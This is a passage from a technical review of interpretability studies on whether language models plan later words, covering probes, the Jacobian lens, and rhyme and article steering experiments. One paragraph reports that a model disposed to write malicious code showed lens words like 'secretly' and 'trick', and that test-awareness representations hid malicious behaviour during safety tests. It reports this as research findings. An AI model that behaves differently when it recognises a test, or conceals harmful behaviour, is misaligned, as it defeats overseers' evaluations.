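A probe on the prompt could succeed because it works out the property itself. With the decoding rule that Dong and colleagues used, nothing about the answer is random, so the prompt $x$ determines the answer $y$ and every property $g(y)$ of it. The hidden state $h$ is also a function of the prompt. If $I$ is mutual information and $H$ is the uncertainty about a property before seeing the prompt, then

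$$I(h;g(y))\ \le\ I(x;g(y))\ =\ H(g(y)).$$

The prompt already contains everything needed to predict the answer. If the hidden state preserves enough of the prompt, a sufficiently powerful probe could predict any property of the answer, in the extreme case by imitating the whole network. The important questions are therefore how simple a successful probe can be and how much better it does than a predictor given only the prompt.

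The small size of the probes is somewhat reassuring on the first point, since a linear map or a network with a few dozen units can't imitate a language model. Random guessing is too weak a baseline to settle the second. One of Dong and colleagues' example questions asks where Sammy might go if he "wanted to go to where the people were", and one of the options is "populated areas". Anyone who can answer the question can predict what a competent model will choose. Similarly, a complicated maths problem probably needs a long solution, whoever writes it. A much better baseline would be a second language model that predicted the first one's answers from the prompt.

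The model's mistakes help show whether a probe detects the answer the model has decided to give or the answer that is likely to be correct. In the first case, the probe should predict wrong answers as well as right ones, while in the second it would do worse when the model is about to make a mistake. Ashok and May's results fit the second explanation better, because the probe's forecasts tended to be wrong on the same questions that the model answered incorrectly. Using the probe's answer instead of the model's also improved accuracy on several datasets, so the two must sometimes have differed.

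Dong and colleagues, however, could predict better than chance whether an answer would be correct. Their question sets overlapped with Ashok and May's, so the difference in results may come from the methods. Dong and colleagues used slightly more complex probes and included hidden states from partway through the answer, when a faulty explanation could already have revealed the mistake.

A probe may also exploit a pattern in the dataset. For the WildJailbreak test, Ashok and May told the model to refuse malicious requests, so a probe that recognised malicious wording would predict refusals well without detecting anything about what the model will do. Testing on a second dataset guards against patterns specific to the first, but not against patterns found in both. For example, if harder problems have longer solutions in two collections of maths problems, a probe could predict solution length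 from difficulty in both.

None of these checks rules out the possibility that the probe has found information the model contains but doesn't use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the information's effect on the model's writing to future research.

### Transplanting the story prompt

Hanna and Ameisen tested it on the story task. They gave models the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. For each model, they kept only the four most common animals and trained probes to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. They scored the probes with F1, which combines the share of predictions of each animal that are correct with the share of its appearances that the probe finds. A perfect score is 1. On Llama 3 8B, the probes scored 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first, similar to the original result. Two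 of the Qwen3 models also scored around 0.6, while others remained below 0.5.

Next, they paired each prompt with another that had led to a different animal. In every layer, they replaced the hidden state at the first prompt's last token with the one from the second prompt, then let the model write. Because they replaced every layer, it didn't matter which one held the information that the probe had found. The first word of the new sentence was bound to match the first word the model had written after the second prompt, because the model predicts that word from these states.

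Every model tested switched to the second prompt's animal in under 10% of cases, and to any other animal in under 30%. The information the probes found therefore had little influence at the place where they found it. The effect was larger in Llama 3 8B than in the Qwen models, but still small.

This is strong evidence against a choice stored only at the last token. It is weaker evidence against any early choice, because the rest of the first prompt was still there. The model might have stored the animal at several of the prompt's tokens, or it might have used the opening sentence to choose the same animal again. Hanna and Ameisen note that if several features are relevant, an experiment would have to change all of them. In the carrot couplet, by contrast, a change at the line break alone redirected the whole line.

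They also doubt that planning would help the model with this task. In one story, Mia and her father are polishing their car, and the model continues with "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Many animals can be small and curious, so the model could have written those words before choosing the fox. A simpler explanation for the probe's success is that the setting makes some animals more likely than others. If a story is about a pond, for example, a probe could guess "frog" from a hidden state that represents the pond, even if the model has not yet chosen an animal.

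### The Jacobian lens

A probe can only find properties that researchers have thought to look for, but decoders that produce words can also reveal unexpected ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces one such decoder, the Jacobian lens, which is the technique that found "halfway" and "done" in Claude's hidden states as it counted to five.

An older technique, the logit lens, takes a hidden state from a middle layer and multiplies it by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's output into scores for words. This works well in the late layers but less well in earlier ones, which represent information differently. The tuned lens corrects for this with a linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. But on problems with an intermediate step that the model doesn't write out, the tuned lens tends to show the answer instead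 of that step.

The Jacobian lens starts from the effects of a hidden state. The researchers calculate how a tiny change to the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would alter the last layer's states at the same position and every later one. They then average these effects over positions and over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

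The method reads a hidden state by multiplying it by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's usual final step, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Because of the averaging, a high score for "orange" reflects a general tendency to say the word and does not predict that it will appear in this text. In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" in several layers.

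The lens also provides a way to intervene. Each word has a direction $v$ in the hidden states of a given layer. To exchange a word $s$ for another word $t$, the researchers put the two directions side by side in a matrix $V=[v_s\;v_t]$, calculate how much of each the hidden state $h$ contains, and swap the two amounts:

$$c=V^{\dagger}h,\qquad h_{\text{new}}=h+V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big).$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the two amounts in $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. The rest of the hidden state is unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

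In a set of 50 similar questions, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap also worked on a rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night," swapping "fight" for "light" changed the end of the next line from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed as well.

### Readable information that the model does not use

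The same study also tested a simple version of an ordinary probe. For each unspoken concept, such as China when a question contains a clue pointing to it, the researchers averaged the hidden states from many prompts that implied the concept. They then split the resulting direction into a part made up of lens words and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the probe's variance, but swapping it changed the model's answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also prevented the change from reaching the lens words in later layers.

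So the model answered without relying on most of what this probe detected. The parts it used and didn't use both contained real information, and an accuracy score would not have distinguished them.

Sometimes the model does not use the words that appear in the lens. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on the language (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all four tasks. When the researchers replaced it with "French", the model named French as the language and gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as the author. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence in the middle. Results were similar across eight passages.

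The model needs information about the language to continue in Spanish, but it doesn't get that information from the representation that the lens reads. An experimenter who found "Spanish" in the hidden states and then saw Spanish text follow might reasonably but wrongly conclude that this representation caused the model to continue in Spanish.

In another test, the model used information that the lens did not show. When it continued passages whose lines had a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no number for their length. The numbers appeared only when the researchers asked for the count or for something that depended on it. The model may therefore be keeping track of where its text is going even when the lens shows nothing.

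Removing lens words gives an idea of how much writing depends on them. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active ones, except any word the model was already likely to say next. At most positions in ordinary text, this changed the model's predictions much less than it did on two-step questions, where the strongest version reduced accuracy to almost zero. The model can apparently do much of its word-by-word writing without these representations. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify sentiment and find answers in a passage, but its summaries, translations and sonnets became much worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5.

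The "global workspace" of the title comes from a theory of consciousness in which information becomes available for report and reasoning when it enters a store that many brain processes can read. The researchers argue that the lens words have a similar function. To test this, they swapped one country for another in questions about its capital, language and continent, and did the same with months, animals and numbers. The model gave the expected new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The success rate was lowest for numbers, perhaps because the model represents small numbers in a way the lens doesn't capture.

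### A plan or a disposition

A forecast of refusal differs from a forecast of "rabbit" because it may reflect a disposition instead of a plan. A disposition makes a kind of behaviour more likely without specifying any later word. A person in a bad mood will probably reply curtly, but may not have planned to.

Ashok and May's probes cannot distinguish forward planning from backward planning. In the tests with unanswerable questions, the model discussed the question before answering or abstaining, so a plan could have shaped the discussion. If the model had already decided to abstain, its discussion should have led up to that decision. To test this, researchers could change the hidden state so that the model abstained where it would have answered. If only the final decision changed, this would be evidence of forward planning at most. If the discussion also became a case for abstaining, that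 would be a sign of backward planning, although a general increase in caution could have the same effect. Researchers would therefore need to check whether the change also made the model more cautious in responses that didn't end in a choice between answering and abstaining.

The lens study includes a decision that is closer to a plan, though a very short one. In the prompt, the researchers described a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and told the model that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. They asked it to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, and to reply with a single letter. The lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad case. When the researchers swapped these representations, the model reversed its choice in both cases. The representation of a course of action therefore caused the model to take it, but the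 action was the very next token, so there were no words in between for the representation to influence.

Other lens words look more like dispositions. In a model that researchers describe as disposed to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing these representations could bring out malicious behaviour that otherwise stayed hidden. Recognising a test is a judgement about the present situation, and it can affect everything the model writes afterwards without representing any particular future sentence.

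The study's training experiment does not fit neatly into either category. The researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in uninterrupted conversations, though they had not trained that behaviour directly. In those conversations, the lens now showed words such as "ethical" and "honest", and removing them undid most of the improvement. The model seems to use a representation of something it would say in other circumstances. This representation guides its behaviour but is not a plan to say those words, since the model may never say them.

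### How a decoder can invent content

A decoder that outputs words can mislead more easily than a probe, because its output resembles a thought. Pal and colleagues built a display that shows four predicted tokens for every hidden state in a prompt. For "Marty McFly from", the state at "from" in a late layer gives a convincing "Back to the Future". But the display also shows four tokens for states that can hardly contain such a prediction. At "Marty" in the first layer, where a hidden state encodes little beyond the token itself, it shows phrases such as "the court held". In the middle layers, the surname "Donough" appears, although the prompt is about McFly.

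The decoder always produces some text, and because it is itself a language model, that text tends to be plausible. Its learned prompt may also help it match the model's output on average, whatever the hidden state contains. The model's confidence offers a partial check on the decoder's reliability. When GPT-J gave its next token a probability above 90%, the decoder was right about the token after it 95% of the time, compared with 26% when that probability was below 30%. But even a correct result does not show that the information came from the hidden state, because the decoder can also easily complete highly predictable text without it.

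The Jacobian lens is less able to introduce information that isn't in the hidden state, because it applies a fixed linear map and cannot compose sentences. But it ranks the whole vocabulary even when the hidden state contains nothing it can express, and in roughly the first third of the layers the results are mostly noise. It also ranks only single tokens, so a concept that needs several will appear as a set of related words or not at all. A researcher then has to decide which words in the list matter and what they mean together, and can easily notice a word that fits an explanation, such as "halfway", and overlook one that doesn't.

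A word can also appear in the lens because the prompt mentions it. When the researchers told Claude to ignore a concept while copying a text, the concept appeared more often than when they had not mentioned it, though less often than when they told Claude to think about it. Seeing a word in the lens is therefore poor evidence that the model intends to write it, particularly if the word is already in the prompt.

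The swaps can be used to check individual readings, because if a reading is invented, swapping its concept for another should not produce the specific new answer predicted. The researchers also showed that swapping an intermediate concept takes effect in earlier layers than swapping the final answer, so it is unlikely that swapping "spider" worked only because its direction contained some of the direction for "8". Most of this evidence comes from Claude models, but readings from open models are available on the website Neuronpedia, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on one of them.

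## Whether a planned rhyme or noun shapes the words before it

If a model plans a later word, the plan should affect the words before it. The carrot couplet is evidence that this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and four research groups have since looked for the same effect in open models. Their conclusions seem to conflict. *What's the plan?* calls such planning universal and reports it in models with as few as one billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that it is still rudimentary at 14 billion parameters. Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found only one that uses rhyme information stored at the line break. Nainani and colleagues found that a two-billion-parameter model plans at some steps and improvises at others.

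The four groups disagree less than they seem to. They defined planning differently and changed hidden states in different places, and one did not examine the words before the rhyme.

### Choosing "an" for a noun that comes next

In the simplest case, the model plans only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen prompted models from Alibaba's open Qwen-3 family with descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Before each description they put a completed example, such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist", so that the model would continue with an article and a noun. The right continuation here is "an accountant", and the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" rather than "a".

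In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for accounting were active at the word "is", before the model had written the article "an". These features strengthened others that promote the word "accountant", which strengthened features that promote "an".

The full test had 458 descriptions, of which 353 required "a" and 105 required "an". Hanna and Ameisen measured recall, the share of cases requiring an article in which the model wrote it. Recall for "a" was above 80% at every model size, but a model that always writes "a" would score 100%. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters never wrote "an". Recall for "an" rose through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and passed 80% only at 14 billion.

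To test whether the noun features caused the choice, the researchers set them to zero in cases the model had got right, which lowered the probability of a correct "an". In cases the model had got wrong, multiplying the same features by five sharply raised the probability of "an", while multiplying randomly chosen features did not help. Where the right article was "a", neither zeroing nor multiplying the noun features had much effect, probably because the model defaults to "a" and uses the noun only to switch to "an".

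The boost also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These models evidently have the connection from noun to article but do not always activate the noun strongly enough to use that connection. Far fewer noun features were active when they wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an".

The vector for "accountant" might resemble the vector for "an", so that boosting one directly boosts the other. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by boosting the noun features while holding all the model's other features fixed. This made the effect much weaker, so most of the effect depends on the intermediate features that promote "an". Alternatively, the model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word, in which case writing "an" would just be the start of writing that unit.

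Their second task makes that explanation less likely. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model should continue with "is 1", and it is unlikely to have stored "is 1 dog" as a unit. Models with at least eight billion parameters always chose "is" when the answer was 1. Smaller models mostly chose "are" and then wrote "there are 1 dog". The smaller models could do the subtraction, since every model gave the right number when the researchers supplied the right verb, but they didn't use the result to choose the verb. So a model that can work out a later word doesn't necessarily plan for it.

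The skill does not automatically carry over to other languages. In Spanish, where the article has to match the noun's gender, recall for the feminine "la" never exceeded 60%. The models had few features for the coming noun, and changing them had little effect. Chinese uses measure words between a number and a noun, somewhat like "head" in "four head of cattle". Hanna and Ameisen took ten sentences and replaced the noun features in one with those from another. This produced the expected measure word in 20% to 52% of cases, more often in larger models. They suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with the common cases that matter most for prediction.

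### Steering Qwen-3 towards a different rhyme

Couplets leave more room for a plan to shape the text. Hanna and Ameisen gave the same models 985 first lines on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model ended its second line on a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels count as a rhyme.

The researchers traced how the larger models found these rhymes and saw little planning at the beginning of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect the approaching line ending directed the model's attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyming sound were active. The model then copied the sound forward. When the researchers activated the near-end features early, the model rhymed more than two tokens too soon and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

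They then tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for its sound by −3 and activated features for another couplet's sound at seven times their original strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. This is a fairly large effect, given that the models rhyme only about 60% of the time without interference.

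Steering also changed the earlier words of the line, and in these larger models it changed them more than random sampling did. If the changes were planned, they should suit the new rhyme. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from the original and steered lines and had the model supply it while they continued to steer. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often after either line. When they stopped steering but kept the steered line, the model went back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The changed words therefore did not seem to prepare for the new rhyme, and Hanna and Ameisen concluded that the models plan forward but not backward in couplets.

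There were hints of planning over a few words. In a small minority of couplets, a feature for a particular final word, such as "night", was active in the 14-billion-parameter model before it wrote "in the night". Activating such features in ordinary children's stories sometimes produced suitable phrases, such as "had a recurring dream" for "dream". But even in this model, only about 10% of the results were coherent, contained the target word and had adapted the preceding words to it.

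### Removing the first line

*What's the plan?* reports the broadest test, with 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families that have between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers used 10 rhyming sounds and 105 first lines for each. To steer a model from one sound to another, they averaged its hidden states over 85 first lines for each sound and took the difference. For a change from "-ing" to "-ight", the steering vector is

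$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar h_{\text{-ight}}-\bar h_{\text{-ing}}\big),$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state at the chosen position and layer. They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break.

Steering at the last word worked in every model. Apart from two of the weakest, the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed correctly. In one example, Gemma 2 9B without steering followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

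The regeneration test checks whether the earlier words in a line lead to its rhyme. Suppose a first line ends in "brick" and the model continues "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", then have the model finish "And stood for years, enduring every". The model no longer has "brick" in its input, so if it still ends the line on an "-ick" word unusually often, the remaining words must make that ending more likely.

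All 23 models did better than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often other rhyming sounds appeared. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to their own rhymes. By this test, the rewritten words suit the new rhyme, contrary to Hanna and Ameisen's conclusion.

The researchers also looked at how the rhyme affects the words before it in Gemma 2 9B. After "And stood for years, enduring", the model normally prefers "every trick", but when steered towards "-ain" it prefers "sun and rain". The researchers left the model unsteered and replaced only the outputs of two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, with those from the steered run. In four couplets, this reproduced between 59% and 93% of steering's effect on the model's preference between the first words of the two continuations.

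This is some of the most direct evidence for backward planning in an open model, because the measured change is in a word before the rhyme, such as "sun". Both heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they mainly affect predictions late in the second line. Hanna and Ameisen found a similar late look back in Qwen-3. The sample is small, and the researchers chose points in the line where steering already had a large effect.

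### Why the two tests give different answers

Let $L$ be the first line, $c$ the model's original second line without its last word, and $c'$ the steered version. Hanna and Ameisen compared the probability of the new rhyme $r'$ after the two versions while steering continued:

$$P_{\text{steered}}(r'\mid L,c')\quad\text{and}\quad P_{\text{steered}}(r'\mid L,c).$$

The regeneration test instead measures $P(r'\mid c')$, with no steering and no first line.

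In Hanna and Ameisen's comparison, steering pushes the model towards the new rhyme whichever line it is given, which could hide a small contribution from the line itself. When they turned steering off, the first line was still present and favoured the original rhyme. A line such as "Soaring above bathed in a golden" could therefore favour "light" and still end on a different word when the first line ended in "wing". The regeneration test removes both influences and can detect a slight bias towards the rhyme, but it doesn't show that this bias matters when the first line is present.

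The choice of models may also have contributed, because the Qwen3 family that Hanna and Ameisen studied may be unusually bad at rhyming. *What's the plan?* notes that the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters rhymes slightly better than the instruction-tuned Qwen3 model with eight billion.

The regeneration test also has a weakness, because a line can lead to a rhyme through its subject. A first line about a bird's wing makes a second line about birds likely, and "sing" fits such a line whether or not the model planned it. Steering partly controls for this, because the first line stays the same while the rhyme changes. But the steering vector may carry meaning as well as sound. Many "-ight" words, including "night", "light" and "bright", concern light or darkness, so a vector averaged over lines that end in them could push the model towards that subject. Averaging over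 many rhyme words reduces this problem, and the researchers replaced training lines that used the same word too often. A stricter test would use a vector built from words that share a sound but have unrelated meanings.

### The line break as a planning site

Ma and Rui looked for the planning site, the place where replacing a hidden state changes the rhyme. They compared the last word of the first line with the line break after it in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

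A control experiment used 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text, to test whether probes could also predict distant words from hidden states in ordinary text. The probes became less accurate with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than a baseline that used only token frequency. In couplets, the rhyme word comes on average about eight tokens after the line break, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than probes on ordinary text predicted words at that distance.

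Hidden states therefore do not generally contain information about a word eight tokens away. But the first line of a couplet narrows down the couplet's last word much more than ordinary text narrows down a word at the same distance, so a probe could do better in couplets even if the model had no plan. In the largest models of all three families, probes at the line break also clearly outperformed probes one token later. In Gemma 3, this gap appeared at every size and grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion.

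Ma and Rui patched hidden states between the prompts in each of five pairs, generating 20 completions per pair for each layer and position. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the line break's hidden state after layer 33 redirected the rhyme in 63% of completions (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Replacing the last word's hidden state worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30, just as replacing the line break's became effective. They call this a handoff from the last word to the line break.

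Patching at the line break had almost no effect in the other 13 models, even in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, where the probes had found clear rhyme information. Steering with averaged vectors gave the same result for the largest model of each family.

To find out how information about the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui ranked attention heads by how strongly they attend from the line break to the last word. Patching any single head, or the top three together, had no effect. They patched the top five so that only information from the last word could change the heads' outputs. This redirected the rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole hidden state. Patching random sets of heads had no effect. The 90% is a rough estimate because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the contrast with random heads is clear.

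*What's the plan?* also found a strong effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B, and another in Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. So at least two open models can use rhyme information from this position, but Gemma 3 27B does not depend on it. When the researchers prevented later tokens from attending to the line break, the model still rhymed and planned well. It failed only when they also blocked attention to the last word. The model seems to keep the rhyme information in both places. When patching makes the two differ, the model usually uses the information at the line break.

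Patching tests only forward planning here. In the examples Ma and Rui list, the prompt already contains the first words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". A model with no planning site at the line break could still produce words that suit the rhyme by attending directly to "fright".

### Changing a plan or changing the cue

Most of the successful interventions on couplets altered the last word of the first line, which the model has to rhyme with. In one example, Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state for "bliss" with the one for "joy", and the children in the poem "all became a toy". They did this at an early layer, where a hidden state represents little more than the word itself. This is much like typing "joy" in the prompt, and a model that chose its rhyme only at the end of the second line would respond the same way.

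If changing a position alters a later word in a predictable way, that does not by itself show that the position held a plan for the word, because changing any relevant part of a prompt can have this effect. This is a serious objection to part of the argument in *What's the plan?*, which reasons that changing a position that held no plan would not alter the later word predictably. Changing "Dallas" to "Miami" in a question about state capitals changes the answer from "Austin" to "Tallahassee", although nobody would call "Dallas" a plan to write "Austin". Steering at the last word usually worked best in the lower layers, which fits the idea that it changed the cue.

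The objection is much weaker against the regeneration results. A model that used the rhyme only at the last word would write the same lead-up whatever the rhyme was, apart from differences in subject. If the lead-up favours the new sound, the model must have used that sound before reaching the end of the line. This holds whether the researchers introduced the sound by changing a plan or a cue.

The results from Gemma-3-27B are stronger evidence against the objection, because the line break has no sound of its own. Rhyme information can influence the model from there only if the model has moved it there. But the model may have copied only the sound of the cue, "-ight", without having chosen a word such as "night".

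*What's the plan?* tests whether models represent a specific word or only its rhyme sound. The researchers built steering vectors from first lines that strongly suggested either "night" or "light", and applied them at the line break after a line ending in "tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so a vector that carried only the sound could not make the model prefer one to the other. Steering changed the probability of a particular word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The larger model seems to represent something about the word itself, although the "night" and "light" vectors may again have differed in subject matter. In both models, steering toward a particular word was harder than steering toward a sound.

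The "accountant" experiment largely avoids the objection. The prompt describes an accountant but never uses the word, so the features that Hanna and Ameisen changed represent something the model inferred. *What's the plan?* reports a similar experiment using questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an eye" and "a heart". Steering at the end of the question shifted the model's choice towards the article that fits the new noun in all 23 models. The vector may have changed how the model interpreted the question, but the model still had to use the expected answer to choose the article.

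A smaller experiment checked whether steering changes the expected answer or only the word before it. Gemma 3 27B was given a prompt in which 4 of 7 keys were lost, and had to complete "Now there". When steered towards an answer of 1, it wrote "is" in 93% of samples and gave the number as 1 in 58%. Supplying "is" without steering never produced a 1, which suggests that the vector affected more than the verb. Steering worked unusually well on this question. Across all the test questions with an answer of 3, it changed the number to 1 only 9% of the time.

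### Planning and improvising in one small model

Nainani and colleagues avoid the cue problem by excluding target words that already appear in the prompt. They suppress features for a specific later word, without adding a target of their own, and check whether that word disappears and the words before it change.

They applied this to Gemma-2-2B with the carrot prompt. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." and they found no planning at any step. Features for "habit" influenced the text only at the last word, where features for sounds such as "et" combined with features for compulsion, as in "had to grab". The model apparently found "habit" only at the end, from a sound and a meaning.

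This result comes from a single couplet. The criteria require a feature for a specific word, so a model that had chosen only the sound in advance could count as improvising. The result therefore does not contradict the evidence in *What's the plan?* that small models write towards a rhyming sound.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues studied 60 simple problems that its instruction-tuned version could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not clearly classify the other 36. In one planning case, the model had to sort a list of subjects and marks by mark and wrote `sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. The "1" tells Python to sort by the second item in each pair. Features for "1" were already active at "sorted". When the researchers suppressed them, the model closed the bracket after "marks", which would sort the list by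 subject.

The comma has the same role here as "an" before "accountant", since it belongs there only if more is to follow. But the conditions for planning are less independent than they look, because any disturbance that replaced the comma with a closing bracket would also leave no place for the "1". The criteria exclude cases where the output becomes nonsense, but the 13 cases would be more convincing if the criteria also required a comparison with suppressing unrelated features.

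| Study | What counts as planning | Where researchers intervened | Test of the earlier words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen, articles | A representation of the noun causes the model to write it and a suitable article | Noun features just before the article | Whether the model writes "an" |
| Hanna and Ameisen, couplets | The same, with a rhyming sound in place of the noun | Sound features at the end of the first line | Whether the new line suits the new rhyme, with the first line present |
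| *What’s the plan?* | An early representation causes the later word, and the words before it make it more likely | One token at the end of the first line or question | Whether the line leads to the rhyme without the first line; choice of "a" or "an" |
| Ma and Rui | Replacing a hidden state redirects the rhyme | Last word of the first line, or the line break | None |
| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing features for a specific later word removes it and changes words before it | Earliest position where the features have this effect | Whether the words change |

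### Model size and instruction tuning

Larger models did better on nearly every measure, but the studies disagree about the model size at which planning begins. For articles, they disagree mostly because they measure different things. *What's the plan?* counts any shift between "a" and "an" in the expected direction, and a one-billion-parameter model can show a shift while getting many articles wrong. Hanna and Ameisen count correct answers, so their measure misses an influence too weak to overcome the preference for "a". The questions in *What's the plan?* were also easier, because the researchers kept only those that at least two of three small models could answer.

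Some of the apparent growth in planning for rhymes may just be growth in the ability to rhyme. All the rhyming measures in *What's the plan?* rise with a model's success at rhyming. The measures were less closely related for couplets that the models rhymed reliably, where models that adjusted their words earlier in the line did not necessarily rhyme better.

The effect of instruction tuning, in which developers train a base model to follow requests, depends on the task. In *What's the plan?*, tuned models rhymed better than their base versions and scored higher on most planning measures. Hanna and Ameisen found that tuned models were much better at choosing "is" in the subtraction task but slightly worse at choosing "an". They suggest that the article task resembles the text base models learn from, whereas instruction tuning puts more emphasis on mathematics.

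Nainani and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B on their 24 classified programming tasks. The base model solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model had planned. If the six failures had been distributed at random among the 24 tasks, the chance of all six being planning tasks would have been about 1.3%. Those tasks may have been harder, but individual cases suggest that the base model also plans and sometimes chooses the wrong target. When asked for the $n$th tetrahedral number, which is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, it represented both the "2" it needed and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. This is evidence that tuning improves the choice between plans that the base model can already form.

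### Which claims hold on every test

The most consistently supported claim is that an expected noun can influence the article before it. Two groups found this in different models, one by changing features for the noun and the other by steering at the end of a question. The effect is reliable only in larger models, at least in the Qwen-3 family, and it affects only a single word.

All the couplet experiments that changed the end of the first line could redirect the rhyme, except in the smallest models. Because of the cue problem, this shows only that models use the first line to find a rhyme. It is less certain whether they choose the rest of the second line to suit that rhyme. The regeneration test and the two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B suggest that they do, but Hanna and Ameisen's test found no benefit from the rewritten words. The results are easiest to reconcile if the rhyme has a modest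 influence, mainly on the last few words of the line, where both groups found that models retrieve the rhyme from earlier text.

The claim that planning is universal therefore holds only in the weak sense that, in all 23 models, a coming rhyme or noun affects some of the words before it. Far fewer models represent the rhyme at the line break. Two Gemma models show a strong effect there, but neither has been shown to control the specific final word as firmly as the rhyme sound.

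## How far ahead the representations reach

The rhyme in a couplet comes about eight tokens after the line break. A paragraph can be ten times that long, and a reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before it answers. Researchers have looked for information about the model's future output at all these distances. They have mostly read hidden states without changing them, so they have mostly found predictive representations, which may or may not be plans.

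### A few tokens ahead

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small transformers, built like the smallest version of GPT-3, on several kinds of text. They wanted to know how much of a model's work on a prompt concerns tokens after the next one. One discrete code, $Z_H$, summarised the hidden states at every position of the prompt and in every layer but the last. Another, $Z_\tau$, summarised the last-layer state from which the model produces a later token, with $\tau=0$ for the first token it writes. They then calculated the mutual information between the two codes:

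$$I(Z_H;Z_\tau)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

The probabilities come from counting how often each pair of codes occurs together. If the model's computation on the prompt were used only to predict the next token, the value should drop quickly as $\tau$ grows.

It did drop quickly on sentences from an artificial grammar, in which each token depends mostly on its neighbours. It was about a fifth of its initial value ten tokens into the continuation. It also dropped quickly in a larger model, with 0.3 billion parameters.

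The result was different for path finding, where the prompt listed the connections of a random graph in random order and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The labels of the points were arbitrary, so the model had to work out each graph from its prompt. On paths with two intermediate points, the prompt code carried more information about the second point than about the first. On paths with four, it was informative along the whole path.

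Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might. The result for the short paths may have a simpler explanation. The prompt lists a direct connection between the second intermediate point and the goal, so the hidden states could single out this point before the model has found a complete path. Mutual information cannot distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could distinguish them by changing the representation of the second point and checking whether the model then chooses a different first point.

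### Paths the model does not take

Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy that shared no points with them. When a model had written one of the correct paths, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided the information its prompt code carried about the other correct path by the information it carried about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means that the code carried more information about the unused correct path.

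| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

The models therefore kept some information about a correct answer they did not give, though much less of it on long paths. This doesn't show that they compared the two paths, because a model that simply marked every point near the goal would also carry more information about the unused path than about the decoy.

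### Training a model to predict several tokens

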